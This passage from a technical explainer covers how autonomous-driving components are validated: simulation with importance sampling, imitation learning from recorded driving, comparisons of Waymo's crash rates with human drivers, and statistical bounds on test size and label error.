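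On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in altered traffic as in natural traffic, but testing was only 2,100 times faster. The weights differ from crash to crash, and a few heavily weighted crashes can dominate the estimate.

Feng and colleagues checked the weighted results against 234 million simulated drives in natural traffic, and the rates for each type of crash agreed. This confirms that the weighting works, but both sets of results came from the same traffic model. The track tests included the real car's steering and braking, but the other vehicles existed only in software, so the tests did not show whether the car's sensors would have detected real vehicles. The method covered only traffic and road layout, not weather.

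Importance sampling cannot account for a manoeuvre that the simulator never produces. The 2025 version of the safety assessment therefore averages the natural probability of each manoeuvre with a measure of how dangerous it would be, so every natural manoeuvre remains possible. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They estimated about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A system that crashes this often would soon do so in natural simulated traffic too, so importance sampling saves the most simulation when testing systems that rarely fail.

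### The real data behind the weights

The weight of 0.001 in the pedestrian example is correct only if the event happens once in 10,000 km on real roads. If it actually happens once in 5,000 km, the true collision rate is four per million km instead of two, and more simulation would not reveal the mistake.

Suppose the developer got the frequency from 100,000 km of recordings that contained ten such events. The 95% confidence interval for the true average over that distance is 4.8 to 18.4 events. The collision rate could then be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.7 per million km, even if the simulator is otherwise perfect and however long the developer runs it. Narrowing this range to about ±10% would take nearly 400 recorded events, or almost 4 million km of real driving.

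Someone also has to find these events in the recordings. If a labelling model overlooks half of the pedestrians who step out from behind vans, the estimated collision rate will be half the true rate. Such errors can multiply in Feng and colleagues' method, because each drive's weight is a product of many probabilities. If the natural probabilities at ten successive steps are each 10% too low, the weight is 65% too low.

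### When simulated results count as evidence

Before simulated results can support a safety claim, the developer has to show that the simulator is accurate enough for that use. Zhu and colleagues stress that plausible images are not enough, because a model of the errors made on simulated images may not hold for real ones.

Part of the assessment covers only the simulator. In *PASS*, a single flight path controls the images, motion measurements and reference positions, which all share a clock and coordinate system. Without this, a mismatch between two parts of the simulator could be mistaken for an error in the navigation software.

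The rest requires comparison with real data. Zhu and colleagues propose measuring, separately for each stage of the approach, whether a simulated coastal airport resembles real coastal airports more than real desert, mountain or urban ones. They do not present this measure as a safety threshold, and a simulator could pass the check while still drawing the runway lights too bright.

Stronger evidence comes from testing the same component on simulated and real data and checking whether the simulated results predict the real ones. *YOLO-RWY* allows such a check because it scores several modified versions of a standard detector on both the synthetic and the real test images in LARD.

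| Change to the standard detector | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 54.5% |
| Random colour, blur and weather effects during training | 74.9% | 56.3% |
| A module that takes in more of the surroundings (LSKA) | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| A module that combines details at several scales (BiFPN) | 75.8% | 55.3% |

The random effects helped most on real images but lowered the synthetic score, so a developer who relied on synthetic tests would have rejected them. Another module, AFPN, raised the synthetic score more than BiFPN did but made the detector worse on real images. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Still, developers could use a simulator that consistently scored designs 20 points too high if it ranked them correctly, but this one did not do so reliably.

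For the braking car, a developer could repeat 50 track tests in the simulator and compare the real and simulated results for the distance at which the car detects the dummy and the speed of any impact. The track tests should be new, because engineers may have tuned the simulator to match the old ones. They also need to include some failures. If the car stops in all 50 real tests and all 50 simulated ones, the agreement provides little evidence that the simulated car would fail where the real one does.

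Developers have to compare simulated and real results under the conditions in the safety claim, because agreement in dry daylight does not support simulated results for rain at night. Statistical methods such as Sim2Val can then combine many simulated results with a few real ones. For the rarest dangers, developers may have no real cases to compare. They can stage milder versions on a track, with a dummy that steps out a little earlier or a car that drives a little slower, but they have to use engineering judgement to decide whether the simulator remains accurate beyond those tests.

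## Recorded driving and crash records as data for decision components

Simulators need recordings of real traffic to reproduce how people behave and how often dangerous events occur. A decision component can also learn directly from these recordings, because they show what a human driver did in each situation.

### The driver's action as the label

Suppose a driver slows from 50 to 20 km/h for a woman standing at the kerb. The recording of the seconds before the car slowed becomes the input of a training example, and the path the car then took becomes the label. The car's motion sensors measured that path, so nobody has to label the example by hand. Engineers call this imitation learning, because the network learns to reproduce what the driver did.

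The method can produce hundreds of millions of labels. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses 59.8 million 30-second recordings from Waymo, about 500,000 hours in all. In each training example, the network receives five seconds of history and predicts the next eleven. A new example starts every 1.5 seconds, for a total of 541 million. Making one label for each by hand would take 2.4 million hours at 16 seconds per label, the time professionals needed to draw each box in the pedestrian dataset STCrowd.

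The recordings also include the paths of other road users, but the car's perception component measured these paths, so as labels they contain its errors. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on other road users' paths alone, then tested them on the recording car's own path. Ten miles of other road users' paths improved the models about as much as two or three miles of the car's own driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so footage from cheaper cameras may be less useful.

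Some labels still take extra work. A left turn is correct only if the driver wanted to go left, so the network must be given the route. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) used software and maps to label turns and lane changes in more than 8,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings. Keeping to the lane made up 91.8% of the labelled data.

### What the recordings leave out

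The label records what the driver did, which may differ from what the driver should have done. If most drivers pass a crossing too fast, for example, the labels there are systematically wrong. Baniodeh and colleagues used only recordings in which Waymo's safety drivers drove manually. This probably improves the labels, but it excludes the much larger supply of driving by ordinary car owners.

Recorded driving contains almost no crashes. Human drivers on city streets have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's training set would contain about 23 at that rate. Careful drivers also avoid danger early, so the recordings have few examples of escaping it at the last moment.

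The recordings don't include the driver's reasons either. A car may slow down for a pedestrian, a speed bump or the car in front, and a network can rely on the wrong cause and still predict the path correctly. Often it can predict the path with hardly any information about the cause, because a car that has been going straight usually continues to do so. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can do well on standard benchmarks using only the car's own motion. Naumann and colleagues withheld the car's past path from their network to make it rely on the camera image.

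Finally, nobody knows what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. Suppose the driver passed a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, and that recorded path is the label. A planned path that leaves 2 metres and another that leaves 1 metre are both half a metre from the label, so the usual measure of error treats them alike, although the wider pass is safer.

A simulator can estimate the missing outcomes if its road users react realistically. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a Waymo system in which a "critic" model flags poor decisions from over 100 million driverless miles. The flagged situations go into a simulator for reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives rewards for good results.

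### How driving models improve with scale

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A larger model could process fewer examples within the same computing budget, so for each of seven budgets they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss.

As the budget grew, the best model size increased in proportion to compute to the power of 0.63, and the best number of examples to the power of 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and the best number of examples about 2.8 times as high. The ratio of the exponents is 1.43, which Baniodeh and colleagues round up when they write that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as data. This ratio compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale, so if the data double, the model should become about 2.7 times as large.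 Given the stated margins of error, the ratio could be from about 1.1 to 1.9.

The reason lies in how the loss depends on model size N and number of examples D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other two terms come from having too small a model and too few examples. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split, shifting a little compute between N and D does not lower the loss, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. N then grows in proportion to D^(β/α). If β/α is 1.5, the loss due to too few examples falls faster with scale than the loss due to too small a model, so the model has to grow faster than the dataset to keep the two terms in balance.

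Driving models still need a lot of data. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and so trained on far more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model must train on a great deal of it to cover the less common manoeuvres.

The loss fell predictably with compute but began to level off. Possible causes include the limited dataset, repeated passes through it, heavily overlapping examples and details missing from the perception data. Repetition did little harm to the video-generating models in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, possibly because training adds different random noise to the footage on every pass. A recorded path provides the same training target on every pass, so the finding may not apply to decision components.

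Baniodeh and colleagues also tested the models' driving in 30-second simulations, where some vehicles replayed their recorded paths and others reacted. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures fell steadily with compute, which is encouraging, but the measure counts a hesitant drive and a collision equally, so collisions alone may have fallen more slowly.

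### Good predictions, bad driving

An open-loop test compares the planned path with the recorded one without carrying out the plan, so the next prediction starts from wherever the human driver went. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plan, and the next prediction starts from the resulting situation.

Naumann and colleagues ran both tests on the same kind of planner, which receives a camera image, the car's current motion and a route command and plans the next three seconds. They trained it on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. In the open-loop test, the error at the end of the planned path kept falling as the training data grew, reaching 0.91 metres with the full dataset. In the closed-loop test, the planner had to keep a simulated car on a highway with hardly any traffic. The average distance before it left the drivable area levelled off at about 1 km, or 36 seconds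 at 100 km/h, once the training data reached 256 hours.

If a planner steers half a degree too far left at 100 km/h, the car drifts about 24 cm in a second. An open-loop test records a small error and puts the car back on the human driver's path. In a closed-loop test, the next image comes from a position 24 cm further left, and the next error adds to the first. The car soon reaches positions that human drivers are seldom in, so the training data contain few examples of how to get back.

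One remedy is to add examples of cars recovering from such positions, as Naumann and colleagues suggest. Unlike recorded driving, these examples don't come with labels, so someone or something has to supply the correct action for a situation the human driver never got into.

The plateau may also be partly due to differences between simulated and real camera images. Neither varying the images during training nor using a larger planning network removed the plateau.

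Baniodeh and colleagues think other researchers found weak links between open-loop and closed-loop results because those researchers compared planners of different designs. But Naumann and colleagues kept the design the same while adding data and still found the plateau. Waymo's results more likely differ because its models receive a finished description of the surroundings, so they don't have to interpret simulated images. Waymo also had about 60 times as much driving data. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that a better open-loop score means better driving until they check this for their own planner.

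Even open-loop gains eventually require much more data. Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and 5% would take 273,000. These estimates are probably too low, because when they used results from up to 2,048 hours to predict how much data would reach the final error of 0.91 metres, they estimated 4,793 hours, but it took 8,192. A larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

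### Adding the right situations

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used about 30,000 hours of driving, divided into 4 million examples and 23 types of situation. Open-loop error fell by about 12% each time the data doubled. In closed-loop simulation, the safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

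They then picked two types of situation that the planner handled badly and increased the number of examples of these types, but kept the training set at 2 million.

| Situation | Examples in training | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 m |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 m |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 m |
| Joining a highway from a side road | 643 | 0.786 m |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 m |
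| | 2,569 | 0.593 m |

For the lane change, about 17,000 extra examples cut the error by a third. If this situation followed the average trend, the same improvement from randomly chosen driving would take roughly eight times the whole dataset, or some 14 million more examples. Targeted collection is clearly more efficient here. However, the test was open-loop and covered only two situations, and the reported results do not show whether the planner got worse at anything else. Lane changes are also much easier to collect than near-collisions.

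A planner can sometimes handle a situation it has never seen by combining familiar ones. Zheng and colleagues removed all examples of steering around an obstacle on a highway from the training data. When trained on 50,000 other examples, the planner did worse in that situation than in similar ones, but with 2 million the difference disappeared. It had apparently combined highway driving with avoiding obstacles at low speed.

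Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained planners on up to about 90,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset to study how dataset size affects what planners learn. The imitation planner's results in closed-loop simulation levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. A planner trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer collisions after at most 10,000 scenes, presumably because its training included the results of its own mistakes.

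Jeon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the expected positions of nearby vehicles from the planners' internal signals. With more data, the planners got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still registered the critical vehicle too late. Correcting a wrong prediction inside the network often made the planned path safer. This suggests that the planners could use the right information but did not obtain it in time, a weakness that had not shown up in average driving scores.

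### Labels that give a reason

Reasoning labels are meant to supply the missing explanation. Abbaspour and colleagues mention the "Chain of Causation" labels used with NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models. These labels link evidence in the scene to a driving decision. For the woman at the kerb, a label might record that she turned towards the road, that she could step out within two seconds, and that the car therefore slowed down. DriveLMM-o1, a 2025 dataset, contains step-by-step explanations of perception, prediction and planning.

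Checking a reasoning label is harder than checking a box, because no sensor measured why the driver braked. Several partial checks are possible:

- Software can compare the stated decision with the recorded path. A label that says "slow down" is wrong if the car accelerated.
- Reviewers can watch only the footage up to the decision and confirm that the evidence was visible by then. Someone who has seen the woman step out will easily find signs of it in the earlier frames.
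- Two people can explain the same decision independently. If they often disagree, the labels are unreliable, though agreement may only show that both chose the most obvious explanation.
- A simulator can remove the supposed cause. If a trained planner still slows down without the pedestrian, she was not the reason for the planner's decision, although the human driver may have had a different one.

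Reasoning labels therefore cost more than recorded paths, and their errors can easily be systematic. For example, a language model writing the labels may cite a pedestrian whenever one is in view. Even an accurate explanation may not determine what the trained network does, a problem named in the title of the 2026 paper *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*.

### Crashes of driverless cars

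Crash records from deployed vehicles have the highest fidelity because they come from real sensors, software, roads and people. Waymo publishes the largest such record that also includes the corresponding miles driven. Waymo's safety data page reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

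| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three events, the reduction could be anywhere between 85% and 99% from random variation alone. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

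Waymo's advantage over human drivers also depends on the type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Old crashes can also become test cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

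Evidence from crash records arrives late. Waymo combines crashes from all its software versions because splitting the mileage would leave too few crashes per version. The combined record therefore reflects past software better than the version now on the road. Determining how severe a crash was may also take time, because Waymo relies on police reports to count serious injuries and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

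### How under-reporting changes the comparison

Automated-vehicle companies have to report even small crashes to NHTSA, but human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and 60% of those with only property damage. Waymo therefore divides the police-recorded rate of human injury crashes by 0.68. The table shows how much the results depend on that correction.

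| Assumed share of injury crashes missing from police records | Human injury crashes expected over Waymo's distance | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 696 | 183 | −74% |
| 32%, as Waymo assumes | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| 50% | 1,392 | 183 | −87% |

Waymo's cars perform much better in every row, but the number of crashes avoided ranges from 513 to 1,209. In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and states that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. About 330 of those 841 depend on the correction. Waymo is more cautious on its data page, where it notes that the 32% is a national estimate without a confidence interval and that reporting may differ between cities. It applies no correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons may understate Waymo's advantage.

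The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out that adding unreported human crashes to the total requires assuming that those crashes resemble the minor ones reported by automated-vehicle companies. They instead adjusted the automated-vehicle crash count, reading 736 reports from 2021 to 2024 and asking whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them.

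Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of these reports, over about 50 million miles. The result depends heavily on which of them count:

| Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 Waymo reports, against police-reported human crashes | 7.4 | 4.06 | +83% |
| The same, if police records miss half of human crashes | 7.4 | 8.1 | −8% |
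| The 64 Waymo crashes rated "yes" or "maybe" | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| The 25 rated "yes" | 0.50 | 4.06 | −88% |

Teoh and colleagues report the third row, and the other rows follow from their counts. The raw reports, used in the first row, would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. This comparison is poor because many of these reports describe contact that few people would report to the police. In Waymo's current data, 41% of reported crashes with other vehicles or objects changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

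Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between "maybe" and "no" is subjective, but police involvement supports their ratings. The reports mention it in 68% of the crashes rated "yes" and only 16% of those rated "no". The crash rates rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, and companies have no duty to publish such figures. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and about the same in Austin, where the sample was small.

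Injury counts need careful interpretation because a driverless car may have nobody in it. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes of occupied cars. Fewer injuries are a benefit, but they don't all result from better driving. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

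Other critics question which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, partly answers this objection, because Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. In the same article, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says that summary figures can hide unusual failures and minor incidents. Quartz (2026) notes that the mileage also comes only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

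Comparisons over time have also become harder. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA introduced minimum damage thresholds for some reports, so a later fall in reported minor crashes may reflect the new rule. Waymo (2025) mentions the change in its data release notes. Injury and airbag crashes remain reportable, so they are a more reliable basis for measuring trends.

### Why supervised miles are different

Much larger fleets drive with a human supervisor. Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, about 33 times Waymo's driverless distance. This is a huge advantage for training because rare situations turn up more often and developers can search for the ones they need.

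ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* notes that driver-assistance systems still need an attentive driver. Their crash rate over supervised miles therefore depends on both the software and the person who corrects it, and doesn't show how safe the software would be alone.

Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 50,000 miles, and drivers catch 99 out of 100. The fleet then crashes once every 5 million miles. Over 9 billion miles, that would be 1,800 crashes, enough to measure the crash rate of software and driver together very precisely. But software that made such mistakes only once every 500,000 miles would have the same crash rate if drivers caught nine out of ten. Without a driver, the first system would crash ten times as often as the second. Drivers can also choose when to switch the system on,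 so the roads and weather in the data may differ from those a driverless car has to handle.

Records of when drivers took over would help to separate the two. A developer still couldn't tell from them whether a crash would have followed, since a driver may intervene out of caution or to change the route. The developer could replay each takeover in a simulator without the intervention, but the result would depend on how accurately the simulator predicts what the car and everyone around it would have done next.

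## How many test cases a failure-rate claim needs, and how accurate their labels must be

The lower the failure rate a developer wants to claim before release, the more test cases the claim needs. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) requires test data to be unseen, representative and correctly labelled. If the data meet these requirements and the cases are independent, a short calculation gives the number of cases needed.

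### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails in a share p of all cases. The probability that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, claiming a failure rate below 0.002 at 95% confidence takes 3/0.002 = 1,500 cases without a failure. At 99.99% confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2, and the developer needs about 4,600 cases. SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking demonstrator, is allowed one false detection per 1,000 images, so showing that it meets this limit at 95% confidence takes 3,000 images without a false detection.

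If the component does fail during the test, the developer needs more cases:

| Failures in the test | Number that replaces 3 | Cases needed for a bound of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2,370 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3,150 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 5,260 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 8,480 |

The developer has to fix the number of cases in advance. Someone who keeps adding cases until the bound drops below the target will pass unsafe components more than 5% of the time.

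### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

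Measuring the fatality rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that developers would have to observe 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

The US rate for 2025 was almost unchanged at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). This lowers the required distance to 272 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars have driven 271.3 million miles, so they may seem to have almost passed the test.

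Whether Waymo's cars have driven far enough depends on what counts as a failure. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If this death counts and is the only one, the required distance rises to 431 million miles. The national rate is also a doubtful benchmark, and Waymo advises against using it because crash rates vary from place to place.

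### What prior evidence can save

Developers usually know something about a car before they road-test it. Bayesian statistics lets them state a belief about its failure rate in advance and update it with the test results. But if the test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the starting belief. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) therefore ask the developer for only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and then assume the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits it.

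For a test without deaths, this worst case is simple. Either the car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, or it is only just worse than they are. The calculation for Kalra and Paddock's target, p = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, goes as follows:

1. A belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe.
2. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
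3. Over n miles without a death, the odds grow by a factor of about e^(pn).
4. Solving e^(pn) = 2.1 gives n = 69 million miles.

With only a 10% belief, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. This is more than Kalra and Paddock's distance, whereas a strong belief reduces that distance by three quarters.

The reduction in testing is justified only as far as the evidence supports the belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. A developer would also need to know how often similarly verified systems had turned out to be as safe as hoped, and learned perception components still have only a short record of this.

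After a death, a developer who started with a strong belief that the car is safe needs more test miles than one who used no prior belief. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million without a prior belief. This is because the stated belief allows for the possibility that a safe car is almost perfect, and an almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone. In that worst case, a death is strong evidence that the car is not one of the safe ones.

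New software raises a similar problem. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full. If the developer is only 99% confident, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence they require another 170 million. The 170 million miles are more than the old version needed, because the developer has a strong belief about the old version's safety but only a comparison for the new one.

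### Why 100,000 frames may count as 2,000

All these calculations assume independent cases, but video frames are not independent. If a network misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later.

Let r be the correlation between errors in two frames of the same clip. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all frames in a clip succeed or fail together. In a clip of m frames, each frame's error is correlated with those of m − 1 others, which makes the variance of the failure count 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be for independent frames. A test of n frames is therefore worth only

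n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent cases, a number called the effective sample size. For 1,000 clips of 100 frames with r = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 100,000 frames are worth about 2,000.

| Correlation r | Effective sample size of 100,000 frames | Approximate 95% upper bound if no frame fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 50,300 | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 9,170 | 0.033% |
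| 0.5 | 1,980 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the length of the clips raises it only from 1,980 to 1,990, whereas doubling the number of clips raises it to 3,960.

The developer has to estimate r from failures, so a test without any failures provides no estimate. The cautious choice is then to count each clip as one case, as in the last row. Even this can overstate the number of independent cases if many clips show the same street on the same evening. The miss rate per frame also differs from the rate at which the car fails to brake, because an automatic brake may work despite one missed frame but not despite twenty in a row.

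Extra frames often add few new locations. Argoverse 2 has nearly four times as many samples as nuScenes, but they occupy only 1.7 times as many 60-metre squares, according to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023).

### Testing on streets from the training data

The same paper measures how much test scores in online mapping can rise when training and test data come from the same places. In online mapping, a network draws the lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from its current sensor data, without a stored map. In nuScenes, 85.5% of the test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample, and in Argoverse 2, 41.9% do. A network can score well on such samples by recognising the place and recalling its layout.

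To remove this shortcut, the researchers divided both datasets by location, kept the training and test sets at the same size, and retrained the networks. They also tried holding back whole cities or districts. The table gives the average precision of one network, MapTRv2, using camera images alone.

| Division of the data | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| By location within the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
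| By city or district, averaged over several divisions | 21.4 | 45.5 |

One network trained on the original division correctly drew a side road that was not visible in any of its camera images, which supports the explanation. In another experiment, training on four times as many frames from the nuScenes drives raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 points on the division by location. The extra frames therefore mostly helped it memorise places.

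A pedestrian detector would probably lose less, because pedestrians move on and the original divisions were designed for moving objects. But it could still learn to ignore the bins and signposts along the training streets, which would make ghost braking seem rarer than it is. Testing on more cases from those streets would not reveal this.

### Adding the label error rate to the failure rate

Wrong labels can hide failures even in a test with independent cases from new places. If a labeller and the component both miss a stop sign, the test counts the component's answer as correct.

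Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, derive a limit on the damage. Every real failure belongs to one of two groups:

- The test counted it. The share of such cases is at most the measured failure rate.
- The test did not count it. This can only happen if the label is wrong, so the share of such cases is at most the label error rate.

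Adding the two gives

true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + label error rate

This assumes that every wrong label hides a failure. Kläs and colleagues consider it unreasonable to treat label errors and component failures as unrelated, because cases that are hard to label are often hard for the component too.

Their example is a component that recognises stop signs. The developer wants to show with 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of them, using 100,000 images that contain a stop sign. With perfect labels, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the measured rate has to stay below 0.1%, and the component passes only if it misses fewer than 64. The limit falls by more than half because random variation is proportionally larger for smaller counts.

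The first two rows of the table come from their example, and the others continue the calculation.

| Wrong labels | Room left for measured failures | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 148 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63 |
| 0.15% | 0.05% | About 25 |
| 0.19% | 0.01% | None |
| 0.2% or more | None | No test is large enough |

Once the label error rate reaches the target failure rate, even a component that agrees with every label cannot pass, whether the test has 100,000 images or 100 million. More images reduce the random variation in the measured failure rate but not the label error rate.

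The label error rate also needs evidence. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating it from agreement between labellers or from repeated measurements, although labellers can make the same mistakes. To show with 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the labels are wrong, experts would have to recheck about 9,200 randomly chosen images and find no errors. The example assumes the 0.1% is known, so it leaves out this uncertainty.

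If the developer picks images that labellers have marked as containing a stop sign, the test leaves out any signs they overlooked. The bound still works, but the label error rate then has to include the share of real stop signs without a label. Experts can estimate this share only if they also search the unselected images.

The same 0.2% must also cover risks other than label errors. In the example, the component is outside its operational design domain 0.05% of the time, for instance because the car has crossed a border, and Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails there. This leaves 0.15% for failures in the test, or 0.05% after subtracting the label errors. Software that recognises doubtful results during the drive can raise this limit. If it caught 85 of 200 failures in a test, the limit would rise to 0.11%. However, the developer would have measured its success only on failures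 that the labels revealed, and it may catch a smaller share of the failures they hid.

### Label errors in well-known test sets

Actual label error rates are often far above 0.2%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set. The estimate is based on confident learning, a method that flags a label if a trained model confidently predicts a different one. People then checked the flagged cases.

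These were minimum figures, because people mostly checked labels a model had flagged, which misses any error the model shares with the labellers.

Later work found more serious gaps in driving data. For example, Penquitt and colleagues found that at least 18% of the KITTI pedestrians they checked had missing or badly placed boxes. With such labels, the bound could not support a claim of a miss rate below 18%, so safety tests need better labels than benchmarks have usually needed. Jöckel and colleagues include confident learning among the checks for safety test data, with people reviewing and correcting the labels it flags. They also call for an estimate of the remaining errors, since correcting some labels does not show how many others are still wrong.

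### A less pessimistic correction

The bound can be much too high if wrong labels rarely coincide with failures. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a more exact correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In a test of a perception component, a failure corresponds to the disease, and the comparison with the labels corresponds to the screening test.

The correction needs two numbers. Let s be the share of real failures that the labels reveal, and f the share of correct results that wrong labels turn into apparent failures. Then

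measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a test of 100,000 images shows 150 apparent failures, s is 95% and f is 0.05%. The corrected rate is (0.0015 − 0.0005) / (0.95 − 0.0005), or about 0.105%, which means about 105 real failures. The result depends strongly on f. If f were 0.1%, there would be about 53 real failures, and if f were zero, there would be about 158.

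In practice, f is easier to deal with, because experts can recheck all 150 apparent failures and discard the false ones. Failures hidden by label errors are much harder to find. In this example there are about five, among 99,850 images on which the component's output matches the label. If experts rechecked 1,000 of these images at random, they would most likely find no hidden failures and could not tell whether s was 95% or 50%.

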